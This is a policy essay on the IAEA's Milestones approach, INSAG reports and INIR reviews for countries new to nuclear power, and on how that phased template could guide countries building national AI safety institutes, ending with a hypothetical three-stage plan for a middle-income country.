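# The IAEA Milestones approach as a model for building national AI governance capacity

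## What the IAEA asks of a country before its first nuclear power plant

A country that wants nuclear power can buy the reactor abroad. Under the contract that newcomers most often sign, the vendor designs and builds the plant and usually provides staff training. But the country itself must establish a nuclear law and a regulator with the standing to refuse a licence, and its government must be willing to answer for the waste a century from now. A country can easily sign for a reactor before these are in place. The Milestones approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to help countries take these steps in the right order. *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), the current version, sets out the laws, institutions and skills a country needs before its first plant starts up.

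The IAEA is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy since 1957. It publishes safety standards and checks that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to license them. Britain founded one in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. The British institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models.

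Writers on AI governance often borrow from the nuclear field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, finds nuclear models prominent in proposals for international institutions, including the much-criticised idea of an "IAEA for AI". The Milestones guide meets a more modest need. Most governments have no AI safety institute, and some people would like to start one where none exists. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes an institute for the whole continent. For these people, the useful part of the IAEA's work may be its advice to beginners. RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, similarly argued that the four pillars of the IAEA's capacity building for nuclear safety (education and training, human resource development, knowledge management and knowledge networks) could carry over to AI.

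### Three phases and three milestones

The IAEA divides the preparation into three phases. Each ends in a milestone, the point at which a country has finished all of that phase's work and can decide whether to continue.

Phase 1 comes before a country decides whether to have a nuclear programme. The IAEA assumes that the country already knows it needs more low-emission energy and is considering nuclear power as one option. The country then studies what a nuclear programme would commit it to. It reaches Milestone 1 when it is "ready to make a knowledgeable commitment to a nuclear power programme".

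Phase 2 begins if the government decides to go ahead. The country passes its nuclear legislation, sets up the regulator, names the plant's future owner, ranks and investigates sites, and works out how to pay. At Milestone 2 it is ready to invite bids for the first plant or, if it has chosen its supplier some other way, to negotiate a contract.

Phase 3 runs from bidding or negotiation through licensing and construction to commissioning, when staff test the systems, load the fuel and bring the reactor up to power. Most of the spending happens in this phase. At Milestone 3 the country is ready to operate the plant. The guide ends there, although the IAEA wants countries to plan for operation, waste and eventual dismantling well before then.

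A milestone marks finished work and has no set date. According to the IAEA, how fast a country reaches it depends on commitment and resources. The agency puts the time from first considering nuclear power to first operating a plant at "about 10–15 years" in one passage and "at least" 10 to 15 in another. Both figures come from experience with large reactors.

The milestones measure a nuclear power programme, which is broader than a project. A project is the temporary work of developing and building one plant. A programme includes one or more plants, the institutions around them, and possibly related ventures such as uranium exploration. It also lasts far longer, since a single plant commits a country for about 100 years, from construction to waste disposal. A project can therefore be on schedule while the programme is in trouble, for example when construction is advancing but the regulator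 has nobody qualified to inspect it.

Phase 1, in which a country finds out whether it wants nuclear power, costs much less than the later phases. The IAEA cites estimates that the infrastructure, excluding hardware such as grid upgrades, costs 5–10% of the contract price of two 1,000-megawatt reactors. About 15% of that is spent in Phase 2 and over 80% in Phase 3, mostly within the organization that will run the plant. That leaves at most 5% for Phase 1, which is at most 0.5% of the price of the reactors.

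The IAEA assumes that the country has a stable political, economic and social environment. It also assumes that most countries starting out want a proven design that a more experienced country has already licensed.

### The 19 infrastructure issues

In each phase, a country works on 19 "infrastructure issues", where infrastructure covers laws and trained people as well as power lines. The IAEA numbers the issues in a single list, but they fall roughly into four groups.

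| Group | Issues |
|---|---|
| Government and law | National position; management; legal framework; regulatory framework; stakeholder engagement |
| Protection | Nuclear safety; safeguards; radiation protection; environmental protection; emergency preparedness and response; nuclear security |
| Physical plant and materials | Electrical grid; site and supporting facilities; nuclear fuel cycle; radioactive waste management |
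| Money, people and industry | Funding and financing; human resource development; industrial involvement; procurement |

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a country does not divert nuclear material to weapons. "National position" means the government's stated strategy and its commitment to see the programme through.

The IAEA says that the issues are not numbered in order of importance, and warns that neglecting any one of them can cause costly delays or make the project fail. The issues also overlap; for example, waste has its own heading, but the money to deal with it comes under funding.

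Some of the conditions are hard limits. If a country cannot find an acceptable candidate site in Phase 1, the programme cannot go forward. If one reactor would supply more than 10% of the grid's capacity, engineers must first show that the grid could survive its sudden shutdown. Most of the other conditions depend on judgement, such as whether staff are competent or the public has confidence in the people in charge. A country can more easily persuade itself that it has met these.

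### Who does the work

Three organizations share responsibility for the programme. The government sets the policy, passes the laws, pays for the early work and often takes on part of the financial risk. The owner/operator, which may be a state or private company, owns and runs the plant. The regulatory body sets safety rules, licenses and inspects the plant, and enforces the rules.

The government and the plant's operator share responsibility for safety. The IAEA's short summary of the method, *Milestones Approach*, gives the government overall responsibility, while the full guide gives the operator *prime* responsibility as the licence holder. The two statements are compatible because the government has to see that a working system exists, and the operator has to keep its own plant safe. The regulator checks the operator's work but does not take over its duty.

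That check is only meaningful if the regulator has what the IAEA calls effective independence, meaning freedom from undue pressure by government, industry or anyone promoting the technology. The law should separate the regulator from every body with an interest in promoting the technology, including ministries, and give it enough authority, staff and money to act on its own.

The fourth body is what the IAEA calls the nuclear energy programme implementing organization, or NEPIO. It can take any form, including a set of committees, but it should report to a senior minister or the head of government. It can hire consultants, but its leadership must remain national. In Phase 1 it does nearly all the work itself, and in Phases 2 and 3 it coordinates the other organizations. Some of its staff may later move to the regulator or the operator, bringing what they have learned.

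The main product of Phase 1 is the NEPIO's comprehensive report, which must cover all 19 issues. It compares nuclear power with the alternatives, examines sites, the grid and finance, and sets out plans for future laws and institutions. In the report, the NEPIO must also acknowledge that a large release of radiation remains possible and that the country would have to cope with one. Zambia has reached this stage. In November 2026 an IAEA team advised it to finish its report and strengthen its coordination, according to World Nuclear News' *Zambia planning for development of nuclear energy* (2026).

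The report can lead to a decision against nuclear power. The IAEA describes the question at the end of Phase 1 as "whether or not to introduce nuclear power", and expects the report to justify a national strategy only if it recommends going ahead. In practice, the process may slightly favor going ahead. The body studying the question is called an "implementing organization" before there is a decision to implement anything, and one of its Phase 1 tasks is to prepare public information on the potential benefits of nuclear power. The IAEA's own statute also commits it to enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to the world. Still, the IAEA asks countries to make a real decision before signing any contract, and to put the evidence in writing.

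### One issue from start to finish: the regulatory framework

Issue 7, the regulatory framework, gives an idea of what the phases amount to in practice.

At Milestone 1 the regulator for nuclear power need not exist yet. What the IAEA wants by then is a plan, as part of the NEPIO's report, to create one on a timetable that matches the rest of the programme. The plan covers what the law will have to provide:

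- a designated, independent regulator with adequate money and staff;
- its power to write rules, assess applications, authorize, inspect and enforce;
- its authority to obtain outside technical support;
- its relationship to other agencies;
- the licence holder's prime responsibility for safety.

Newcomer countries already have an authority that oversees radiation in medicine and industry. Expanding its role to cover nuclear power may use scarce specialists better than creating a new regulator, though the IAEA warns that a power plant is much harder to regulate than a radiation source. The NEPIO should identify likely senior managers for the regulator during Phase 1, because the regulator has to start work early in Phase 2.

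Most of the work of building the regulator happens in Phase 2. Its new leadership hires and trains staff, designs the licensing process, arranges outside help and starts writing regulations. Rules on siting, design, manufacturing and construction come first, because they could affect the choice of reactor and bidders need to see them. Many of the rules on operation and dismantling can wait. By Milestone 2 the regulator must have enough competent people to approve a site, review and license a design, oversee construction and consult the public. It may rely heavily on consultants and on an experienced foreign regulator, provided it plans to reduce that reliance over time.

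This condition is demanding because the country must be able to judge a reactor before it negotiates to buy one. The IAEA is slightly less strict in its chapter on human resources, where it asks for the competence to review a licence application "early in Phase 3".

In Phase 3 the regulator assesses the preliminary safety analysis report, which sets out the case for the plant's safety, and decides whether to license construction. A newcomer can draw on a reference plant, which is a plant of the same design already licensed in the exporting country, and on the safety assessments by that country's regulator. It may also adopt some or all of the exporting country's regulations, as long as it fully understands them and is competent to apply them.

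The deadlines within Phase 3 are tied to easily observed physical events. Before fuel arrives on site, the regulator must have the people and equipment for its role in an emergency. Before commissioning starts, it must have issued its requirements for the licences involved. The operator has similar deadlines. For example, it must have a full control-room simulator working at least 18 months before fuel loading. At Milestone 3, the regulator has inspection programmes and staff ready for a running plant, has issued the operating licence and can enforce its terms.

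Countries do not always follow this sequence. The IAEA reports that in some cases the regulator has lagged behind the rest of the programme, so it tells the NEPIO to give the regulator's development high priority. INSAG-22, a separate report from 2008, gives more detail on building safety infrastructure.

### Editions and standing

The guide began as a brochure for policy makers, which the IAEA gave to its Board of Governors in March 2007. The first edition, written for a more technical audience, followed that September. The IAEA wrote in the foreword that responsibility for a nuclear programme rests with the country and "cannot be subcontracted or avoided". At that time, Milestone 2 meant only that a country was ready to invite bids.

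The IAEA revised the Milestones approach in 2015 to include lessons from the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident and from the first INIR missions, in which IAEA teams review a country's progress at its request. The revision also allowed for countries that choose a supplier without a tender, through a strategic partner or an agreement between governments. By the 2024 revision, the IAEA had run another 19 INIR missions, and two newcomers that had followed the approach were operating reactors. Nuclear News reported in *IAEA’s updated Milestones for nuclear-curious nations include a focus on SMRs* (2024) that about 30 countries were considering or pursuing a first plant that year.

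The main addition in 2024 is an annex on small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories and install one unit at a time. The IAEA concludes that all 19 issues still apply to them. A smaller plant could need a smaller emergency zone, fewer operating staff and less grid capacity. But the range of skills stays the same, and the regulator and the NEPIO probably need as many people as before. Finding them in time could be harder, because a small reactor should take less time to build. The IAEA expects the total time to be less than 10 to 15 years but acknowledges that no data yet confirm this.

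The guide is not binding, unlike treaties and safeguards agreements, which bind the countries that join them. The IAEA presents its recommendations as expert opinion rather than the consensus of all member states, although members could comment on the text before publication. The guide therefore ranks below the agency's safety standards, which reflect an international consensus and take precedence on matters of safety. Any pressure to follow the guide comes largely from the suppliers and lenders a newcomer has to deal with. The IAEA suggests that suppliers use it to judge a country's progress, and it tells governments that lenders will look for a competent operator and a competent regulator before committing money.

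## How a safety regulator is built and how outsiders check readiness

The Milestones guide covers everything a newcomer needs, from a nuclear law to a strong enough power grid. A shorter IAEA report from 2008, *Nuclear Safety Infrastructure for a National Nuclear Power Programme* (INSAG-22), covers only safety. It is the work of the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel of experts from regulators, research institutes and the nuclear industry that the IAEA convenes to give advice on safety. Richard Meserve chaired the group at the time.

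INSAG defines safety infrastructure as "the set of institutional, organizational and technical elements and conditions" that gives a country a sound basis for a high and lasting level of safety. The definition is broad because, according to INSAG, experience has shown that good design and engineered safety systems are not enough to make a plant safe. A plant also needs qualified managers and staff with a strong safety culture, meaning the shared habit of putting safety first. The country has to maintain the surrounding institutions for as long as the programme lasts.

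### Five phases and how long they take

INSAG-22 divides a plant's life into five phases, from the first studies to the disposal of its waste. The first three largely match those of the Milestones approach. INSAG counts commissioning as the start of Phase 4, the operating phase.

| Phase in INSAG-22 | Duration in years |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision to launch a programme | 1–3 |
| 2. Preparation for construction | 3–7 |
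| 3a. Site selection and study | 2–3 |
| 3b. Design and construction | 5–7 |
| 4a. Testing and commissioning | 1–2 |
| 4b. Commercial operation | 40–60 |
| 5a. Decommissioning | 5–10 |
| 5b. Long-term management of spent fuel | 15 to over 100 |

The stages up to the end of commissioning add up to 12–22 years, yet INSAG also expects a well managed project to take about 10–15 years from first consideration to commercial operation. Both figures can be right only if some of the work overlaps. Even a country that completed every stage in the minimum time would have to save two years through overlap to finish in ten. Site work is probably part of the overlap, since the Milestones guide has countries investigating sites during Phase 2. But overlap is hard on a new regulator, which may have to assess applications while still hiring the people to do so.

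### What makes a regulator effective

According to INSAG-22, an effective regulator needs adequate authority, effective independence, money and competent staff.

The regulator must have the authority to impose real sanctions. The IAEA's later safety guide SSG-16, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (2020), mentions the right to suspend a plant's operation or penalize its operator. The regulator must also be independent of bodies that promote nuclear power and, in INSAG's version, of those that make or carry out energy policy. Its funding can come from the government or from licensees' fees, as long as it is stable.

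Competence is probably the hardest of these for a newcomer. INSAG allows the regulator to get help from internal or external technical support organizations, but the regulator must be able to assess their advice and make the final safety decision itself. If it hired geologists to study the earthquake risk at a site, for example, it would need someone on its own staff who could judge the quality of the study.

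INSAG returned to this problem in the IAEA report *Licensing the First Nuclear Power Plant* (INSAG-26, 2012), published after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The report estimates that a regulator with experience of research reactors typically needs seven years to build the necessary competence, and that one without it could need longer. Its timeline allows only about four years for Phase 2, and the regulator has to start assessing the plant's design early in Phase 3. A regulator founded at the start of Phase 2 would therefore be roughly three years short of full competence when the first application arrived.

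An IAEA survey cited in INSAG-26 found that some governments set very aggressive schedules, established the regulator late and gave it too little money for outside help. New regulators also tend to concentrate on technical knowledge and can neglect other skills the IAEA considers necessary, such as legal knowledge, inspection experience and the ability to manage people.

### Using another regulator's work

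INSAG addresses the shortage of time with a reference plant, which a more experienced regulator has already licensed in the exporting country. INSAG-22 strongly recommends that the newcomer's regulator build a lasting relationship with that regulator to learn from it. INSAG-26 explains how the newcomer can use the experienced regulator's work without simply copying its decision.

The experienced regulator will have written a safety evaluation report on the reference plant, and much of it will apply to other plants of the same design. The new regulator can concentrate on what differs at home, such as the earthquake risk, the temperature of the cooling water, the number of people living nearby or the frequency of the power grid. INSAG-26 divides a plant's safety case into 90 topics and gives guidance on how far a newcomer can rely on an existing evaluation for them.

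The group suggests doing this in three steps:

1. The new regulator studies the experienced regulator's requirements and procedures, and identifies what it lacks itself.
2. It learns how the experienced regulator reached its conclusions, and decides which of them can support a construction licence.
3. Between the construction licence and commissioning, it becomes able to review the final safety analysis in detail. This review includes the parts for which it had earlier relied on the other regulator.

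The third step makes the reliance temporary. By commissioning, the new regulator should be able to assess the whole plant independently, although INSAG expects it to need strong support with abnormal situations for a few more years. INSAG also advises newcomers against the combined construction and operating licence available in the United States, because it would require the regulator to carry out major technical analyses too early.

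All of this depends on another country having licensed the same design. For innovative or unproven technologies, INSAG-22 advises only that the country establish any special regulations early in the process.

### Who answers for safety

The regulator remains responsible for its licensing decisions, however much it borrows. The licensee's prime responsibility for safety is the first of the IAEA's ten Fundamental Safety Principles. INSAG applies it even to turnkey contracts, under which a vendor hands over a finished plant, so the licensee still answers for the quality of the construction. INSAG recommends that the licensee keep its quality managers separate from its construction managers and give them full authority to reject any substandard component.

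For the same reason, INSAG advises against any direct relationship between the vendor and the regulator that is separate from the owner, even though the vendor knows the design best. Instead, the vendor should give the owner the information that the regulator requests. The owner then has to understand the safety case well enough to defend it, which is useful preparation for running the plant.

### From a report to 197 actions

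INSAG-22 is about 30 pages long and leaves much of the detail unspecified. SSG-16 adopts INSAG-22's definition of safety infrastructure and its first three phases, and sets out what a country should do in each phase. The 2020 revision of SSG-16 contains 197 actions in 20 subject areas, from national policy to the transport of nuclear material. For most of them, it names the body that should carry them out.

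Fifteen of them concern the regulatory framework, with three in Phase 1 and six each in Phases 2 and 3. They follow much the same sequence as the Milestones guide but in more detail.

One of the Phase 2 actions is to choose a style of regulation. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator writes detailed technical rules, which make its expectations clear but take a lot of work to write and keep up to date. Under a performance-based approach, the regulator sets safety goals and lets the operator decide how to meet them. It can write fewer rules, but its staff, its outside advisers and the operator all need a high level of expertise to judge whether a design meets the goals. A country can also combine the two. The IAEA wants the regulator to consider which approach to use before recruiting, because the choice affects how many people it needs and what they must know.

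SSG-16 also has a higher standing than INSAG-22, because it is one of the IAEA's safety standards, while INSAG-22 is the advice of an expert group. SSG-16 is still a guide, so its actions are worded with "should" and countries may take equivalent measures instead. The stronger "shall" appears in the IAEA's separate safety requirements, and the main purpose of SSG-16 is to set out when countries should start meeting them.

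### How a country assesses itself

A country can complete many of these actions on paper without being ready. The IAEA's *Evaluation of the Status of National Nuclear Infrastructure Development* (NG-T-3.2, 2022) gives countries a method for evaluating their own progress. For each of the 19 infrastructure issues, it lists the conditions a country should meet by the end of each phase, with examples of evidence that it has met them.

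In Phase 1, a country must have a plan for an independent regulator and have chosen the regulator's future senior managers, which is much the same condition as in the Milestones guide. As evidence, the country could show what it has done to give those managers experience, or how it is cooperating with established regulators abroad.

The evaluators give each condition one of three ratings: significant actions needed, minor actions needed or no actions needed. The country then draws up an action plan, with a deadline and a responsible organization for each gap. The IAEA wants the evaluators to judge whether the work behind the country's documents is good enough and whether the plans for the next phase are realistic, and it warns against ticking off documents as in an audit.

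The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2021), which looks back on ten years of external reviews, describes self-evaluations that contain claims without evidence or leave out important ministries. Some countries cite their laws as proof that they have met a condition, but a law that gives a regulator its duties does not show that the regulator can perform them.

### The INIR mission

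An INIR mission is an outside check on the self-evaluation. It begins when a government requests one in writing from the IAEA. The government should complete its self-evaluation report eight to twelve months before the main visit. The IAEA reviews the report and asks for more work if necessary, and a preliminary visit settles the agenda and the make-up of the team.

The team usually has 8 to 11 members, drawn from IAEA staff and outside experts. Each should have at least 15 years of experience in one or more of the 19 issues. During the main visit, they interview officials from the organizations involved and draft a report. The visit is short, so the team depends heavily on what the country has written beforehand. The mission to El Salvador in May 2026 lasted eight days, according to Dalton (2026) in *IAEA Completes First INIR Mission In Central America*.

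The final report lists recommendations, suggestions, and any good practices that other countries could copy. The country adds the recommendations and suggestions to its action plan, and the IAEA uses that plan to decide what help to offer. A follow-up mission 18 to 30 months later checks on progress.

Some governments invite a mission early, knowing they have not met all the conditions, because they want help planning the remaining work. Others wait until they have done nearly everything and want to show that they are ready for the next phase. A long list of recommendations may therefore mean only that a country invited the mission early.

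The process is voluntary. The government decides whether and when to have a review, and the IAEA regards the choice to start a nuclear programme as a sovereign decision. A government that requests a mission commits to all the steps, including the follow-up. The IAEA lists 18 main reviews of Phases 1 and 2 before 2018, but only five had led to a follow-up by April 2020. Three others had led to a review of a later phase.

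Construction also does not have to wait for a follow-up. Uzbekistan had its Phase 2 review in 2021. The follow-up began on 22 June 2026, according to Interfax's *IAEA mission begins assessing development of Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that builders poured the first concrete that month.

### What ten years of reviews found

Between 2009 and April 2020, the IAEA carried out 30 INIR missions in 21 countries, including the five follow-ups. Two of the others, to the United Arab Emirates and Belarus, were trial reviews of Phase 3. The agency's summary of findings covers Phases 1 and 2. It uses words such as "most" and "several" instead of counts, so the problems can be ranked only roughly by how common they were.

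Every Phase 2 mission found that more work was needed to develop staff at the main organizations and to involve the public and other stakeholders. Most found that the regulator and the future operator needed more expertise to prepare or review a licence application and to oversee construction. Most of the countries at this stage had a law on radiation or nuclear regulation, but had not yet passed a comprehensive law suited to nuclear power.

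In Phase 1, the most common gaps were in planning. Most countries had not worked out what the infrastructure would cost, which made it hard for ministries to budget for it. Most also needed better plans for their regulatory framework. By contrast, reviewers raised almost no concerns about procurement in Phase 1, and most countries in Phase 2 met the conditions on safeguards.

Reviewers found that few countries had set up the NEPIO, the body that coordinates the preparation, as the separate organization with its own staff and budget that the IAEA had originally expected. Most used a steering committee whose members kept their existing jobs. Reviewers also met regulators that had tried so hard to be independent that they barely communicated with the operator, although SSG-16 asks for frank and open discussion between the two.

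In several countries, the plant project was moving ahead before the necessary infrastructure was in place. The IAEA observes that infrastructure often takes longer than planners expect, because it depends on national decisions, new laws and new organizations. It warns that a project that gets ahead of its infrastructure may face delays or extra costs. Follow-up missions found that some countries had carried out their action plans but others had fallen behind, mostly because politicians had put off decisions about the programme.

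## How the nuclear template is applied to national AI institutions

Writers on AI governance often invoke the IAEA, but few seem to use the Milestones guide, INSAG-22 or the INIR reviews directly. Sophia Hatz discusses none of these in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field.

Some authors come fairly close to the Milestones approach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites the IAEA on safety cases, the structured arguments that a nuclear plant is acceptably safe. He suggests that AI companies could submit something similar before they train a very large model. Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, draws on the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations, though for an international framework rather than a national one. The four pillars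 of capacity building that RSIS wanted to carry over to AI are probably nearest to the Milestones guide in purpose, since they concern how a country acquires skills. But a country could start with any of the pillars, because they are not sequential steps.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA's safeguards, which its inspectors carry out, are the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. Altman's suggestion is closer to the subject of the Milestones guide because it concerns a national regulator.

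The IAEA is an appealing model partly because few international bodies do what it does. According to Lawfare, it sets standards and carries out inspections, while the UN's climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN mainly serve research. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage expects an AI version to know where the biggest data centres are and to be able to inspect them, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium.

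Designing an AI agency around nuclear safeguards is a different job from preparing a country to regulate a technology. In the nuclear field, international authority covers verification and reporting, while national regulators keep control of plant safety. Safeguards are only one of the 19 issues in the Milestones approach, so a design based on them covers little of the other 18, including how a country finds competent staff or gives a regulator its powers.

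Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks at safeguards in unusual detail. Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looked for an AI counterpart to each. Three of them show how much the prospects vary:

- A database of public information on AI models and hardware is highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies.
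- Voluntary reporting by developers is moderately feasible. Companies already publish descriptions of their models' capabilities and risks, but they decide what to include.
- Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware have low feasibility, since they need a central authority with the power to demand them.

The first tool could also suit a small national institute. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific articles and other public material, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries.

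Belfield's proposal resembles the Milestones approach most closely in form, because it also proceeds in phases. In the first of four domestic phases, companies notify the government before large training runs and may later have to submit a risk assessment. The second phase tightens security, the third adds usage reports and data centre audits, and the fourth lets regulators decide whether a potentially dangerous model may be released. Five further phases, from tests by national AI safety institutes to trial inspections, lead to an international agency.

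However, these phases mostly set out the sequence in which companies take on duties and international cooperation grows. They do not describe how a country without a regulator would build one. Belfield assumes that international governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. A country that hosts none of these companies or their large data centres would have little use for the first three domestic phases, though it might still want to test models before allowing their release.

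Belfield does identify a reason for such countries to build institutions. Under a proposed chip agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the international agency had certified its regulation. That would be a much stronger incentive than the pressure from suppliers and lenders that backs the Milestones guide.

Some proposals also include help for poorer countries, but this help is often for computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, quotes a call for technical and financial assistance so that countries in the Global South can build and operate their own computing infrastructure. A country could gain a data centre this way and still have nobody who can test the models running in it.

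### Where domestic regulation stands in the literature

Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas. The first is the early history of a transformative technology, including physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret. The second is international security, where authors adapt ideas such as deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, including the "IAEA for AI". The fourth is domestic safety regulation.

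Work on domestic regulation is relatively new. Hatz suggests that the EU's AI Act and the founding of national AI safety institutes may have created the demand for it. Researchers in this area study nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Several recommend a single external oversight body with a clear mandate, and some stress that the regulator needs deep technical expertise of its own. One proposal would let private auditors check a company's governance and security while a public body runs the model tests that matter most for safety. Others examine nuclear liability law, or the reporting systems through which nuclear operators and airlines learn from accidents and near misses.

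Hatz finds this group of works quite optimistic about building on existing frameworks. But many of the examples are mature regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US aviation regulator. A government can learn from them what a good regulator does, but they are less useful if it has six staff and no law and needs to know whom to hire first.

The review has no separate category for capacity building, which appears mainly in proposals to share the benefits of AI, often in return for accepting controls. So there is little in this literature on the central question of the Milestones guide, which is how a state becomes able to regulate something it has never regulated.

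### Readiness assessments for AI

Several organizations have begun to assess, without using the nuclear analogy, whether countries are ready to govern AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the most detailed assessment of frontier AI described here. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing, and researchers from China and the University of Cambridge led the work.

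The assessment covers 24 countries: 13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three from the two lower income groups. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information available by 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators in six areas and gave each indicator one of five grades, from S (the highest) to D. An S or A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

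| Area | Share of grades that are S or A | Weakest indicator, with countries at S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources and rules for the government's own AI governance (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers and audits of AI systems (6 of 24) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7 of 24) |
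| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident and near-miss reporting (6 of 24) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5 of 24) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5 of 24) |

High-income countries did best overall. The upper-middle-income group and the combined lower-income group did similarly, well below them, although the lower-income group has only three countries, too few to say much about it. The researchers do not total the grades or rank the countries.

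The grades for a single indicator form a kind of ladder. For laws and policies, a country with a national strategy and ethical principles gets a C. Dedicated legislation or rules can earn it a B, and an A also requires an investigation or other regulatory action over a specific AI product. But the indicators are not ordered relative to each other, so a government cannot tell from the grades whether to hire testers before passing a law.

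The grades also give little weight to having an AI safety institute. On the indicator for coordination and regulatory bodies, only an S grade requires one. A country that has an institute but no coordinating body, lead department or regulator with legal powers gets a C.

Unlike INIR missions, this method allows researchers to assess a country without waiting for an invitation. It also avoids a problem that INIR teams found in self-evaluations, because researchers do not treat passing a rule as evidence of carrying it out. However, nobody interviews officials or judges the quality of their work. The World Internet Conference warns that an arrangement may exist even if researchers find no evidence of it. It recommends that countries use readiness assessments to set "phased capacity-building priorities", but does not specify the phases.

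Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) covers only readiness for independent verification of AI systems. Fathom is an American nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations, so it has a stake in the findings. It commissioned more than 50 interviews with policy leaders, regulators, civil society and industry in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It concluded that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to assess across jurisdictions.

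Fathom presents the result as a framework for understanding readiness, which suggests that it is meant to diagnose readiness rather than set out steps. The choice of places also limits what a newcomer can learn from it. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Australia, Canada, France, Singapore, the UK and the EU all had a dedicated AI safety institute by 2025. The interviews may therefore be more useful for extending a system than for starting one.

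UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (2023) has a wider scope. It helps governments see what they would need to do to follow UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, with questions on law, society, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Governments take part in the assessment, as they do in an INIR mission, and it leads to a national report with recommendations that they can turn into a plan. The Milestones approach would mainly add common stages with a test at the end of each, which the methodology does not have.

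### An illustration: three stages for a country without an institute

The following example illustrates what such stages might look like in a hypothetical middle-income country that trains no frontier models. Its ministries buy AI systems from foreign companies for hospitals, tax offices and benefit payments. The country has a data-protection authority and a cybersecurity agency, but no AI safety institute.

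| Stage | Institutions needed | Test of completion | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Study the options | A small coordinating group under a senior minister | A report with costs that covers every relevant issue and compares the options | Whether to have a national AI safety body, and where to put it |
| 2. Build the body | A body with a legal mandate, its own budget and technical staff | The staff repeat part of a foreign institute's model evaluation and can explain any differences | Whether to negotiate with AI suppliers for contracts and test access |
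| 3. Prepare to operate | An incident desk, links to other regulators and a legal power to suspend systems | The staff complete a trial review of a real system and an emergency exercise | Whether to make reviews compulsory for high-risk public services |

In Stage 1, the group should consider at least four options: a new institute, a unit in an existing agency, a share in a regional institute, and no new body. Emma Theofelus, a Namibian minister, favoured using existing institutions. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records that this was raised in discussion as a more feasible approach for countries with limited resources. The IAEA gives countries new to nuclear power similar advice about their existing radiation authorities. A regional institute could also spread the cost. In 2025, Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

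The group's name also matters a little. Theofelus objected that "AI safety institute" already presumes a threat, and the IAEA's "implementing organization" has the opposite bias. A neutral name such as "AI study group" would avoid both problems. The group's report should include a budget, which INIR teams often found missing in Phase 1.

In Stage 2, the new body mainly builds competence. It could start with a database of public information like the one Krawec describes, which would teach its staff about the models in use without requiring access to them. Evaluating models is harder. An established foreign institute may have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, but perhaps not in the country's own languages or for the kinds of fraud common there. The staff can use the institute's general results and concentrate on these gaps, much as a nuclear regulator uses the review of a reference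 plant. Repeating some of the foreign tests shows whether the staff understand the results they are using.

The body also needs protection from the ministry that promotes the AI industry. The law should establish this protection before Stage 2 ends, because the first large contract will probably bring pressure for quick approval.

Stage 3 should be complete before a ministry switches on a system that can cut off someone's benefits or influence their medical treatment. In the emergency exercise, staff suspend a faulty system and keep the service running by hand. This standard is demanding, since only six of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had stable arrangements for incident reporting, and only five had them for deployment controls. A country that met it would be ahead of some much richer countries in these areas.

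Officials from other countries' institutes could check the results after each stage. As with an INIR mission, they would need to interview staff as well as read documents.

### What happens to the 19 issues

Nine of the IAEA's 19 issues carry over to this example with little change. Five concern government and law: national position, management, the legal framework, the regulatory framework and stakeholder engagement. The other four are funding and financing, human resource development, industrial involvement and procurement. All nine transfer easily, partly because they would be familiar to anyone setting up a public agency.

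Five of the IAEA's issues are left out. Radiation protection, radioactive waste and the nuclear fuel cycle have no direct equivalent in AI. The electrical grid and environmental protection matter little while the country only buys AI services, but both would become relevant if it hosted large data centres. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts. That would be 10% of the capacity of a 50-gigawatt grid, the share at which the IAEA wants engineers to study what would happen if a reactor suddenly went offline.

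The remaining five need replacing:

| Nuclear issue | Replacement in the AI example |
|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | Tests of models and of the systems built on them |
| Nuclear security | Protection of confidential model access and dangerous test results |
| Safeguards | Agreements with developers and foreign institutes on access and reporting |
| Emergency preparedness and response | Incident reporting, plans for suspending systems, and manual backups |
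| Site and supporting facilities | Secure computing facilities for tests |

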